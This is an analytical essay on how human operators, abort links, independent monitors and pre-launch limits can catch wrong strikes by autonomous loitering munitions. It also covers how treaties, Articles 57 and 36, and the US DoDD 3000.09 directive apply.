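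How fast an army learns of a wrong strike depends on whether anyone observes the outcomes. If the only record is the munition's own report that it destroyed a launcher, the 30-minute clock may never start. An army that checks strikes against one satellite image a day could fire all 100 munitions, over three hours and twenty minutes, before it sees the first burnt-out lorry. Video from another drone would be quicker, but *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that high-definition links can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres. Staff may also take the first wrong strike for bad luck and wait for a second or third.

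After that, someone with authority has to order a halt. This takes seconds if the crew can stop launching on its own suspicion, but it may take hours if the crew has to convince a headquarters that wants the attack to continue. In the almost five minutes that passed on the USS Gettysburg's radio circuits without a cease-fire order, a crew would launch two or three more munitions at the slower launch rate, or about 30 at one every ten seconds.

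The order must also reach every unit that has the same weapon. Sixty Patriot batteries took part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A day after one of them shot down the British Tornado, according to Scharre, another locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar. The second fatal shootdown came more than a week after the first. Scharre credits the operators with preventing mass friendly fire by regaining control quickly after each failure. They probably limited the losses, but the F-16 incident suggests that not every other battery had been made safe by the day after the first shootdown.

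The number of strikes that could go wrong has grown since then. Ukraine's forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. At the 2025 rate, they would use roughly 140 drones during a 30-minute delay. No single fault could affect all of them today, because many companies make them and people fly most of them by hand.

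### How many weapons one person supervises

Scharre compares a person who approves each attack to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. Each strike needs a separate decision, so one failure doesn't lead to another. This protection weakens as each operator oversees more weapons.

In combat, most drones still need at least one person each. Even the smallest can take up to six people to control and maintain, according to The Straits Times. RUSI reports that one operator can now control 100 drones, where a 2007 study predicted a limit of five, but that Ukraine has not used swarms on any meaningful scale. The Ukrainian company Swarmer's first reported success, in September 2025, involved one operator with a scout drone and two bombers, and the company says it has tested groups of up to 25. In dev.ua's *Swarms of hundreds of drones, controlled by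 a single operator*, a Ukrainian member of parliament predicted that one person might control hundreds at the front in 2026, which looks optimistic given RUSI's account.

Manufacturers and state media claim higher numbers. In March 2026, Chinese state television showed a system called Atlas, in which one command vehicle reportedly manages up to 96 drones. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that nobody has independently verified the claim. The Russian state company Rostec says it has tested ten loitering munitions under one operator. According to Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công*, one drone finds a target, the operator confirms it, and the whole group attacks at once. Although a person approves the attack, one mistaken confirmation sends all ten munitions at the wrong target, so the operator's error becomes a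 fault shared by the whole group.

The best measurements come from American field exercises run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied commanders who directed ground and air robots at mock urban sites. The commanders chose ready-made "plays" instead of steering individual vehicles. In one especially hard experiment lasting several days, they were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum. But Adams also said, in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, that their workload frequently crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time. Such a period is several times longer than the invented munition's entire approach.

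These commanders completed their missions, but that does not show they would catch a wrongly chosen target. A system said to have "one operator" can also depend on a larger crew. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in the same DARPA programme that divided the work among five roles, including an engineer who monitored the health of the network and the robots.

Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many drones one person can manage. *FleetScape* (2026) describes it as based on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a drone can work before it needs attention, divided by the time that attention takes. If each munition needs a 30-second check every five minutes, one person can manage ten. Ten may be fine for monitoring routes and batteries, but it is far too many for catching wrong strikes. An operator who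 checks ten munitions in turn will entirely miss a given 30-second approach four times out of five, unless an alarm draws attention to it.

No single number of munitions per operator is safe in all conditions. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones and reported the colour of one that vanished. Their accuracy fell when the group had grown by eight or more since the previous clip, while changes of two made little difference. The task was much simpler than judging a target, but the result suggests that testers should include sudden increases, such as an operator taking over a colleague's munitions.

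Civil aviation is more cautious. American rules allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026). The regulator has recently let some police forces assign up to four drones to one pilot, the drone maker Skydio reports in *The BVLOS revolution continues*, but those drones don't choose targets to attack.

### Objections to the argument

A backup system can stop a single fault from spreading if it fails for different reasons from the main system. A second classifier that misses 10 per cent of the first one's errors would cut wrong strikes from 10 in 100 to one in 100, but a second copy of the same classifier would not reduce them. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators, and in 2011 one tsunami disabled 12 of them. Scharre cites C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, as a better arrangement.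 Its software blocks fire near friendly aircraft, and a person separately confirms each target.

An army could also vary the software, though it would have to test each version separately. Suppose it divides the 100 munitions among five independently developed versions, each with a 10 per cent chance of a fault that affects all 20 of its copies. The average stays at 10 wrong strikes, and the chance that at least one version fails rises to 41 per cent, but the chance that all 100 munitions strike wrong targets falls to 1 in 100,000. This gain depends on the versions failing independently, which they often won't, because developers reuse training images, open-source code and bought-in parts. The Fourth Law's guidance module, for instance, goes into other companies' drones, so different airframes could share one fault.

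A munition with one warhead can make only one wrong strike, as Scharre accepts for Harpy, but 100 such munitions launched together can do as much damage as one aircraft with 100 missiles. A small magazine therefore limits the damage less than it seems to, and it is more useful to limit how many munitions are in the air before anyone has seen the result of the first strike.

Careful organisations can keep accidents rare for decades, which weakens the claim that accidents are inevitable in practice. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under it. Scharre doubts that many armies could copy this for autonomous weapons. Cheap drones make it harder still, because they change so often that one version's safety record is little evidence that the next is safe. RUSI's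 *One Operator, Many Platforms*, by an advocate of giving each operator more drones, quotes an estimate that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to stay effective.

Human forces repeat errors too, which is the strongest reply to Scharre. The Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same system, and planners at Minab relied on the same outdated label. Orders, training and databases can make thousands of people wrong in the same way, so Scharre overstates how much human variety protects against repeated errors. That variety still gives an army a chance of a warning. If each crew following a bad instruction has a 5 per cent chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance that at least one has done so after 15 strikes is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 per cent. Fifteen copies of the munition would all classify the same lorry as a rocket launcher. A warning also has to reach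 someone who can act on it, and the analyst's note about Minab reportedly never reached the targeting database.

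## Choosing safeguards and testing them

In the latest figures for the invented munition, people stop about 27 per cent of its wrong attacks. Its army can try to stop more of these attacks or reduce the number that begin. Some safeguards only reduce the number that begin, so they don't appear in the formula for the chance of a stop, but they may spare more farmers than a better radio would.

| Safeguard | What it improves | Military cost | How it fails |
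|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in place of veto | Only the operator's objection still matters | No strikes without a link | The operator approves a wrong target |
| Abort command | Timing, arrival and obedience | A receiver, and signals that can reveal the operator | The command comes late, or jamming blocks it |
| Breaking off when the link fails | Stops attacks that no command can reach | A jammer protects real launchers | The munition detects the failure too late |
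| Self-destruction or self-deactivation | None of the four conditions; the weapon is dangerous for less time | Loss of weapons that might still have found a target | The mechanism doesn't work |
| Minimum confidence score | None of the four; fewer wrong attacks begin | Missed launchers | A wrong object scores highly |
| Independent monitor | Objects without a person or a link | Weight, price and some blocked correct attacks | It makes the same mistakes as the main software |
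| Limits on target, area, time and number | None of the four; fewer wrong attacks begin | Targets outside the limits escape | Civilians are inside the limits |

### Approval in place of veto

In approval mode, a wrong strike goes ahead only if the link carries the request and the answer, and the operator mistakenly agrees. If the link works 70 per cent of the time and operators miss half of all wrong targets, 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent, of wrong strikes go ahead. Approval therefore prevents 65 per cent of them, compared with 27 per cent under veto. But the army also loses the 30 per cent of correct strikes for which the link fails. If operators also reject 5 per cent of real launchers by mistake, the loss rises to about 34 per cent.

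The operator's judgement accounts for only 35 percentage points of the 65 per cent, which is not much better than the 27 per cent under veto. The other 30 points come from the failed link, which prevents strikes on lorries and launchers alike. Most of the difference between 65 and 27 per cent therefore comes from what the munition does when the link fails, and designers can choose that separately from the mode.

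| Arrangement | Wrong attacks prevented | Correct attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, and the munition attacks if the link fails | 27% | 3% |
| Veto, but the munition breaks off if the link fails | 57% | 33% |
| The munition requests approval, but attacks if the link fails | 35% | 4% |
| Approval, and the munition holds fire if the link fails | 65% | 34% |

These figures assume that the link fails equally often in correct and wrong attacks, and that the munition detects the failure immediately. The third arrangement allows a strike without anyone's consent, so it is not really approval mode, but a maker could still advertise it as having a human in the loop. A reviewer should ask what the weapon does when nobody answers its request.

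Suppose the munitions select 100 launchers and 100 lorries, which is close to the proportions in the original search box. Under the first arrangement they destroy about 97 launchers and 73 lorries, and under the last about 67 launchers and 35 lorries. The number of lorries destroyed falls from roughly three for every four launchers to one for every two. Approval is a clear improvement, but it doesn't make up for software that selects the wrong target half the time.

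The 70 per cent success rate assumed for the link may also be too low for approval mode. It came from abort commands sent late in the dive, close to the jammer, whereas the munition can request approval while it is still searching from higher up. If the link works 95 per cent of the time at that point, approval prevents only about 53 per cent of wrong strikes, because link failures block fewer of them, but the army loses only about 10 per cent of its correct strikes. The number of lorries hit for each launcher hit stays the same, because a failed link blocks strikes on both alike and only the operator can tell them apart.

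CNAS argues against requiring real-time supervision of every autonomous weapon. A CBU-105's 40 small munitions strike within seconds of release, so supervising each one would take 40 operators. CNAS warns that a blanket rule could push commanders towards unguided weapons that do more harm to civilians. This is a good argument about the CBU-105, because its crew has already chosen a group of vehicles and can approve the release with one decision.

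It is much weaker for a munition that searches farmland for forty minutes. In the original box, the software flags 18 or 19 vehicles. At 12 seconds each, an operator could examine all of them in under four minutes. But an operator with six munitions would spend about 22 of the forty minutes checking flags.

### Breaking off an attack

An operator who aborts a strike needs somewhere safe to send the munition. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that interrupting an autonomous machine immediately can be more dangerous than waiting. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a self-driving car that brakes hard on a busy motorway may cause a crash. The munition's crew should therefore choose a piece of empty ground before launch, so that the operator doesn't have to find one during the abort.

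The munition may also attack the same lorry again, because an abort doesn't change the classifier, which will still score the lorry at 0.91 when the search resumes. The software could bar attacks within 200 metres of the spot, but a lorry driving at 10 metres a second would leave that circle in 20 seconds. Ending the mission would be safe but waste a munition after every false alarm. A better compromise is to put the munition into approval mode after its first abort, because one wrong selection suggests that the software is unreliable in that district.

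To break off automatically, the munition must first detect that it has lost contact. Usually the ground station sends a short signal every second or so, and the munition treats the link as lost after a set period of silence. If that period is 10 seconds and the munition can't turn away in the last 3, the break-off can't prevent a strike when the link fails in the final 13 seconds of the thirty-second approach. A 2-second period shortens this unprotected time to 5 seconds, but the munition would then abandon correct attacks whenever a hill blocked the signal for 2 seconds.

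After that, lost-link behaviour takes one of several forms, and each has its own drawbacks.

- **Return.** The army keeps the munition. But the munition has to navigate home, perhaps while the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation, and it brings a live warhead towards its own crew. An enemy with a jammer can send a whole attack home.
- **Loiter.** The munition climbs and circles, which may restore the link, and nobody has lost the chance to decide. Its battery keeps draining, so it needs another instruction for when the power runs low.
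- **Crash harmlessly.** The munition disarms its warhead and flies into ground that the crew chose beforehand. The army loses the munition, the enemy may recover it, and a field that looked empty on the map may have people in it.
- **Continue.** The army loses no correct strikes to jamming, but every wrong attack that begins without a link will reach its target unless something on board stops it.

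The invented munition could combine the middle two options by loitering for five minutes with its weapon locked and then crashing in the chosen field. On a jammed day when only 45 per cent of messages arrive, the army would lose more than half of its correct strikes by holding fire, so a commander may be tempted to select "continue" instead. To discourage this, the army can require a more senior officer to authorise the change and have the munition record it.

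### The proposed five-second minimum

In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement if a mission made that necessary, provided Congress received notice. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt.

Five seconds is far too short for the hypothetical operator, who needs 12 on average to object and would make only about 4 per cent of objections in time. If the other tested rates stay the same, operators would stop 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.7 × 0.98, or about 1 per cent, of wrong attacks. A 12-second minimum would raise that to 17 per cent and a 19-second minimum to 33 per cent. More time would add almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining failures would come from the operator's judgement and the radio link.

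The effect of the five seconds depends on when they start and end, which ARI's wording doesn't specify. If they run from lock-on to impact, a faster munition that locks on from 250 metres would comply. But signal delays take up 2 of its 5 seconds, and it can't turn away in the last 3, so its stopping window would be zero. If the five seconds are the stopping window, the faster munition would have to lock on from at least 500 metres. If they are a pause before the munition turns towards its target, they would lengthen the original munition's window from 25 seconds to 30.

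What happens when the time runs out matters even more. ARI says its rule would restrict fully autonomous functions to semi-autonomous ones, which suggests that the weapon waits for approval. On that reading, an operator who needs 12 seconds can take 12, and the rule only prevents approvals in less than five. That would help prevent rubber-stamping, though it can't make anyone look at the picture. If the weapon instead attacks when the operator hasn't responded within five seconds, the rule protects almost nobody. Congress would have to settle this in the statute for the five-second minimum to mean much.

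Commanders would probably use the waiver when the protection matters most. Their case for it would be strongest in large, fast attacks or under heavy jamming, when people are also least able to catch errors. Notifying Congress would create a record but would not stop a strike. A waiver that expired after a day, or that required a smaller search box in return, would keep some protection in place.

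The exemption is hard to avoid for a gun like Phalanx. An incoming missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, which could be most of the gun's effective range. But Patriot would probably also qualify, and its friendly-fire shootdowns are among ARI's main evidence for the rule. The RAF board found that the crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide. An exemption for attacks that leave no time to decide would therefore work better than one for whole types of system.

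A pause would give the invented munition's target little chance to escape, because a launcher driving at 10 metres a second moves 50 metres in five seconds and the camera can follow it. Congress could therefore reasonably go further and require makers to show that 95 per cent of trained operators who object to a strike can do so within the stopping window. The invented operator would need about 19 seconds, so the original munition would have to lock on from roughly 710 metres away and the faster one from 1,180. The original, which locks on from 900 metres, would pass if its operator could recognise the lorry from that distance, but the faster one would fail. The ICRC similarly suggests guaranteeing an alert and enough time before an attack starts, but does not specify how much.

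ARI calls its five seconds a precondition rather than a guarantee, and it also asks for training, better displays and a command culture in which scrutiny is expected. The proposal may be most useful because it would require someone to justify removing the operator and sign for that decision. At present, an operator's role can shrink without anyone deciding that it should.

### Software that refuses to attack

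The munition already does not attack anything that scores below 0.85. Suppose its army raises the threshold to 0.95, and the recognition rate falls from 90 to 70 per cent while the false-flag rate falls from 5 to 2 per cent. In the box with 10 military and 190 civilian vehicles, the software would then flag, on average, 7 military vehicles and 3.8 civilian ones. The share of wrong flags would fall from 51 to 35 per cent, but the software would miss two more launchers.

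The pipe lorry that scored 0.91 would now be safe, but another that scored 0.97 would not. A threshold works only if wrong objects tend to score lower than right ones, and distribution shift can destroy that pattern. The experimental Air Force system that was right a quarter of the time still reported 90 per cent confidence, so a threshold just below that would have let its mistakes through. Testers should plot the scores of wrong objects from regions the developers never used, and check whether any threshold separates them from the scores of real launchers.

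Designers can also use the confidence score to decide when a person must approve a strike. The munition might request approval for scores between 0.85 and 0.95, and above that proceed unless the operator vetoes the strike. This saves the operator's attention for doubtful cases, but it gives the least scrutiny to confident errors, which may be the most common kind in unfamiliar terrain. A separate measure of how closely an object resembles the training images would be a better trigger, if tests show that it flags lorries carrying pipes as unfamiliar.

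An independent monitor is a second system that can block an attack but never start one. It might use a heat sensor or a small radar to check the object's materials and shape, and disconnect the guidance program from the controls if they don't match the intended target. It needs no radio link, so jamming doesn't affect it. The ICRC describes built-in fail-safes of this kind for cases in which a person can't intervene. A malfunction or an unknown environment, for example, could trigger them.

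Suppose the monitor blocks 60 per cent of wrong attacks and 5 per cent of correct ones, and the operator in veto mode misses 73 per cent of wrong attacks. If the two catch errors independently, together they stop 1 − 0.4 × 0.73, or 71 per cent, of wrong attacks. If the monitor catches every error the operator would have caught, the total stays at 60 per cent. Testers can find out which case is closer to the truth by giving the monitor and the operator the same set of wrong targets. The monitor helps most if it shares neither training images nor a computer with the main classifier.

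A monitor would be worth having in approval mode too. An analysis of operations in Afghanistan, reported by CNAS, found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused. People made most of those mistakes. A monitor that can block an approved attack protects against the operator's errors as well as the software's, though the operator may pay less attention, expecting the monitor to catch any mistakes.

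### Limits set before launch

The safeguards on older autonomous weapons have mostly been limits on what they attack, where they operate and for how long. The ICRC cites a study that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 could select and attack targets by themselves. As of 2019, most such weapons defended ships, bases or territory against incoming projectiles, attacked objects rather than people, and operated for limited periods from a fixed position. People supervised nearly all of them. Their record is therefore weak evidence about mobile weapons that search for targets among civilians.

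The ICRC distinguishes a weapon's reliability from the predictability of its effects. A landmine can go off whenever something heavy enough presses on it, but the person who laid it can't know whether that will be a soldier or a child. Better engineering doesn't remove that uncertainty, but limits on a weapon's use can reduce it by narrowing what the weapon might encounter.

A smaller search area helps most when the army knows where its target is. The original box contains 7.6 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. If the crew draws a one-square-kilometre box around a launcher that a scout has just confirmed, the software makes 0.38 wrong flags on average and has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the launcher. About 30 per cent of its flags are then wrong, down from 51 per cent in the original box. If the crew picks a square kilometre at random, it excludes launchers and lorries in equal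 proportion. The number of wrong flags falls by the same amount, but they still make up 51 per cent of all flags.

Fresh information is what makes a small box possible. According to CNAS, the American Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. With v for the ship's speed and t for the time elapsed, that area is

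area = π × (v × t)²

Halving the delay between the scout's report and the attack reduces the area where the target could be by three-quarters. A ship moving at 15 metres a second could be anywhere within about 2,300 square kilometres after half an hour, and within a quarter of that area after 15 minutes. A launcher moving on land at 10 metres a second could be anywhere within 4.5 square kilometres after two minutes and within 113 after ten, though roads would narrow that down.

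A time limit reduces the number of civilian vehicles the software examines, because traffic keeps entering the box. If five civilian vehicles enter every minute, another 200 will arrive during a forty-minute search, but only 50 during a ten-minute one. A timer also needs no radio and very little software. The drawback of a shorter search is that the munition misses launchers that emerge from cover after it has left.

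A limit on target type works only as well as the sensor can distinguish permitted targets from other objects. Narrowing the limit from "military vehicles" to "rocket launchers" excludes more objects, but it wouldn't protect the driver of the pipe lorry, because the lorry resembles a launcher more than it resembles a tank. Restricting the weapon to active military radars would protect him, since lorries don't emit radar signals, but it would make the weapon useless against launchers.

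Limiting how many munitions are in the air at once reduces the harm from a fault they all share. If an army launches no more than five until someone has seen what the first one hit, the fault can cause at most five wrong strikes before anyone can notice it. But the army gives up the large simultaneous attack that may be its reason for buying cheap munitions, and five are easier to shoot down than a hundred.

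All the geographical limits depend on the munition locating itself accurately. False satellite-navigation signals could shift the permitted strike area by several kilometres and put a village inside it. Matching camera images of landmarks to a stored map offers some protection, and so does a rule that the munition holds fire if its satellite and camera positions disagree.

### Precedents from mines, torpedoes and submunitions

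Governments have long used treaties to limit weapons that nobody can call back. The 1907 Hague Convention on automatic contact mines, reproduced in the US State Department's historical records, requires a drifting mine to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

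Each rule has a counterpart for the munition. The rule on drifting mines corresponds to a lost-link rule with a timer, the rule on broken moorings resembles a ban on attacks outside the search box, and the rule on torpedoes would disarm a munition that has flown past its target. But the numbers don't transfer, because a mine drifting at one metre a second travels 3.6 kilometres in an hour, while the munition could fly 108 kilometres if its battery lasted. A modern limit should be based on how many people the weapon could reach.

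The convention also had large gaps. Countries whose mines didn't meet its requirements promised only to convert them "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every country in the war had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since. The convention also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which detonate when they sense a ship nearby. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention shaped the customary law on sea mines. Rules drafted today should regulate what a weapon does after control ends, because a rule that names one kind of fuze becomes outdated when engineers invent another.

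Land-mine rules are more exact. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II, requires two mechanisms in anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. One destroys the mine automatically (self-destruction), and the other permanently disables it when an essential part, such as its battery, runs out (self-deactivation). At most 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

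For 10,000 mines, that allows 1,000 to survive the first month and ten to remain dangerous after four months. If 10 per cent of the mines fail to self-destruct, the backup, self-deactivation, can fail in no more than one in 100 of those, since 0.1 × 0.01 is 0.001. The two mechanisms must also fail for different reasons, because a single electronic fault that disabled both could leave all 1,000 live.

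These percentages are limits on design and construction, so they don't show how often the mechanisms fail in real minefields. Even testing them is expensive, because by the 3/n rule testers would have to watch about 3,000 mines for 120 days, without finding one that still worked, to support a rate of one in 1,000. Mud, heat and years in storage could make the field rate worse. To measure that rate, clearance teams have to divide the number of live mines they find by the number laid. The protocol makes this possible in principle, because it requires armies to record how many mines they scattered, when, and how long the mines should take to self-destruct.

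The protocol has been in force since 1998, and the United Nations lists 106 parties. Its strict numerical limits cover anti-personnel mines. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, which are closer to the invented munition, it requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible" and sets no maximum failure rate. It also let countries delay compliance for older anti-personnel mines by up to nine years.

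The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions comes closest to addressing modern autonomous weapons, because it makes an exception for submunitions that find their own targets. The United Nations text defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. A weapon falls outside that definition if it contains fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than 4 kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The weapon must meet all five conditions, so the CBU-105's 40 small munitions are enough to disqualify it.

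This exception limits how many submunitions one weapon can release and how long they stay dangerous, but it sets no failure rate for the two electronic features. It doesn't limit misidentification either, because a submunition that detects and destroys a bus has still engaged a single target object. The drafters wanted to prevent indiscriminate area effects and unexploded bomblets, and the conditions suit that purpose. A legislator who copied them for the invented munition would get a useful cap on numbers and a clean-up rule, but would still need a separate requirement for the false-flag rate.

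### Testing the abort function

Testers should try the abort function under the conditions most likely to make it fail. They can fly the munition with an inert warhead against unoccupied vehicles and record each step, from what the operator sees on the screen to the munition turning away.

| Test | What testers vary | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Late commands | Time of the abort, from 8 seconds to 2 seconds before impact | Distance between the lorry and the point where the munition lands |
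| Degraded links | Jammer power and distance, hills, lost messages, a wrong security key | Share of commands that arrive, and their delay |
| Wrong targets | Pipe lorries and other lookalikes, inserted without telling the operators | Objections, their timing, and whether the attack stopped |
| Untrained conditions | Region, season, weather and viewing angle | Any worsening in the other three tests |

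The first test covers the last seconds before impact. By calculation, a command sent 4 seconds before impact spares the lorry, but one sent 3 seconds before impact moves the munition only 20 metres to the side, which is too close. Real turns may be slower, because the motor needs time to respond and a crosswind can push the munition back. Testers should also freeze the guidance program in some runs, because an abort command offers little protection if it works only when the rest of the system does.

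Testing one difficulty at a time can hide the worst failures. For example, jamming might force the ground station to repeat each command, raising the delay from 1 second to 3. An abort sent 4 seconds before impact passes the late-command test when the link is clear, and one sent 10 seconds before impact passes the jamming test. But an abort sent 4 seconds before impact under jamming arrives with 1 second left and moves the munition only 5 metres. Some test runs should therefore combine a late command, a jammed link and unfamiliar terrain.

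The wrong-target test extends the planted-error exercise to the whole chain, in both approval and veto modes. A fairly small test can answer the main question of whether approval prevents more wrong strikes than veto. If approval really prevents 65 per cent of them and veto 27 per cent, about 25 wrong attacks in each mode would give testers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Estimating the rate for a single mode takes more attacks, and even with 60, a measured rate of 27 per cent would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. If the whole-chain rate is much lower than the product of the separately measured rates, the steps are interfering with one another, and testers should be able to find where from the video and radio logs.

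Conditions the weapon wasn't trained on are the hardest to test, because nobody can list them all. The ICRC notes that testers can't try every possible input, or even know what proportion they have covered. Simulations allow far more runs, but the people who build them have to know the critical scenarios in advance and recreate them accurately. It makes sense to use simulation to search for failures and real flights to confirm them. A team separate from the developers should choose the places and weather for those flights and keep them secret until the software is final.

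The requirements have to be set early, because adding a receiver or a separate cut-off circuit to a munition built without one is expensive. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) reports that, under American practice at the time, a weapon's sponsor first had to judge whether its hazards were acceptable, and initial safety assurance came before the main engineering phase. A contract could state at that stage how late an abort must still work and how strong a jammer it must overcome.

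ARI proposes that each system carry a standard document listing its training data and their gaps, the conditions in which testers have validated it, its known failures, and unsuitable uses. The document should also include abort test results in a form a crew can use. For example, if abort commands become unreliable within a kilometre of a jammer, the crew can draw the search box to avoid known jammers or set the munition to request approval before it flies that close.

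## What law and policy require

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but a crew that launches the invented munition over farmland still has legal duties towards the driver of the pipe lorry. The most important duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article covers attacks of every kind, so it applies to a drone that searches for its own targets.

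### The duties to verify and to cancel

Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to first "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are not civilians or civilian objects. During the attack, they must cancel or suspend it if "it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one".

Neither duty guarantees that the munition will hit the right target. If it hits the lorry, that alone doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, because the crew may have done everything feasible and seen nothing wrong. But planners who skip a feasible check can breach the article even if they hit a real launcher. The UN mission criticised the United States for relying on inadequately verified intelligence in the Minab strike, a criticism that concerns the duty to verify.

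In Article 57, the word "feasible" limits the duty to verify but not the duty to cancel. Amended Protocol II, the 1996 treaty on mines, defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, and lawyers commonly read Article 57 the same way. The duty to cancel arises only when the mistake becomes apparent, but the article doesn't specify to whom. The operator of the invented munition may notice the pipes. If a drone has no radio, the mistake can't become apparent to anyone until after the explosion.

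The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, which binds states through their general practice. The American debate is therefore mostly about what that duty requires.

### Whether the law requires a way to call a weapon back

On one view, precautions taken before launch are enough. Nobody can call back an artillery shell or a fire-and-forget missile, and states have never treated those weapons as unlawful for that reason. The duty to cancel an attack binds people who are able to cancel it, so a crew whose weapon can't be recalled has to take its precautions earlier, by drawing a small search box, setting a short time limit and getting a fresh report from a scout. Turkey, which isn't a party to the protocol either, took a similar position in Geneva in September 2026. According to the UN transcript, its delegate said that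 references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

On the opposing view, a duty to cancel assumes that someone can discover the mistake and act on it, so an army that leaves out the receiver ensures that the duty never arises. Supporters of this view reject the comparison with a shell because a gun crew chooses the specific place it fires at, and the shell lands within about a minute. An autonomous munition may attack forty minutes after launch, and the vehicle it picks may not have been in the area when the crew last looked.

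The comparison with a shell holds for some autonomous weapons but not others. The CBU-105's submunitions strike within seconds of release, so the facts have little time to change and precautions taken before release can provide most of the protection. Those precautions can protect much less against mistakes by a drone that searches farmland. The opposing view is also too broad if it condemns every weapon without a receiver, since the CAPTOR mine had none and, in deep water, posed almost no danger to civilians.

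Article 57 requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapon. Suppose an army has two munitions that could destroy a target, but only one has a working abort link. Choosing the one without a link would be hard to defend if civilians are nearby. The choice would be easier to justify under heavy jamming, which might make the link useless. The legal question is then whether a weapon that could be stopped was available and would have worked, which a reviewer can investigate.

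For the invented munition, the two views lead to much the same answer. In the original search box, about half of the software's flags are wrong, so precautions before launch can't amount to adequate verification, particularly when an operator could examine every flagged vehicle in a few minutes. On the other view, the abort button answers the objection that nobody can intervene, and it can satisfy the text of the article. But it may still save few people, because operators stop only about 27 per cent of wrong attacks. In half of all wrong attacks the operator notices nothing, so the duty to cancel never arises.

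### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of the same protocol applies long before a launch. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This wording suits autonomous weapons because the same software may be safe over open sea and indiscriminate over a village. A reviewer could therefore approve the munition only for areas with few civilian vehicles, or only for use in approval mode.

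The article doesn't specify how to carry out the review. It sets no acceptable error rate, prescribes no tests and doesn't require a state to publish the result or even disclose that a review took place. The reviewer's evidence is unusually important because the state that wants the weapon also judges it, and nobody outside is likely to check that evidence. A review that records only the classifier's accuracy and the existence of an abort button omits figures needed to estimate how many civilians the weapon would kill by mistake.

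Software updates are the biggest gap in the review of weapons that run on trained software. If drones need new software every six weeks, the faster end of the estimate RUSI quoted, an army would field about 17 versions in two years, and a review at the time of purchase would cover only the first. A retrained classifier or a lower confidence threshold can change how often a weapon attacks the wrong target, but it is debatable whether either change makes it a "new weapon".

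Governments came close to addressing this in 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September meeting, records Ireland's disappointment that negotiators had removed a provision on legal reviews of modified systems. The American delegate said the group had needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications. Until states settle this, an army can decide for itself which changes call for a review. It could sensibly review any change that might alter the false-flag rate, the stopping window or the abort function, and then repeat the tests for whichever of these the change affects.

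### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, DoDD 3000.09, is the most detailed public policy of any major military power. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) calls the current version the first major update since 2012. The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which depend on the weapon and the mission. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that the people who authorise or operate such weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

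The directive's stated aim since 2012 has been to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The Federation of American Scientists lists causes named in the 2012 version, including human error, degraded communications, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. The list is open-ended, so it can also include a trained classifier mistaking a lorry for a launcher, which can happen without a coding error or a malfunction. To keep failures rare, the directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.

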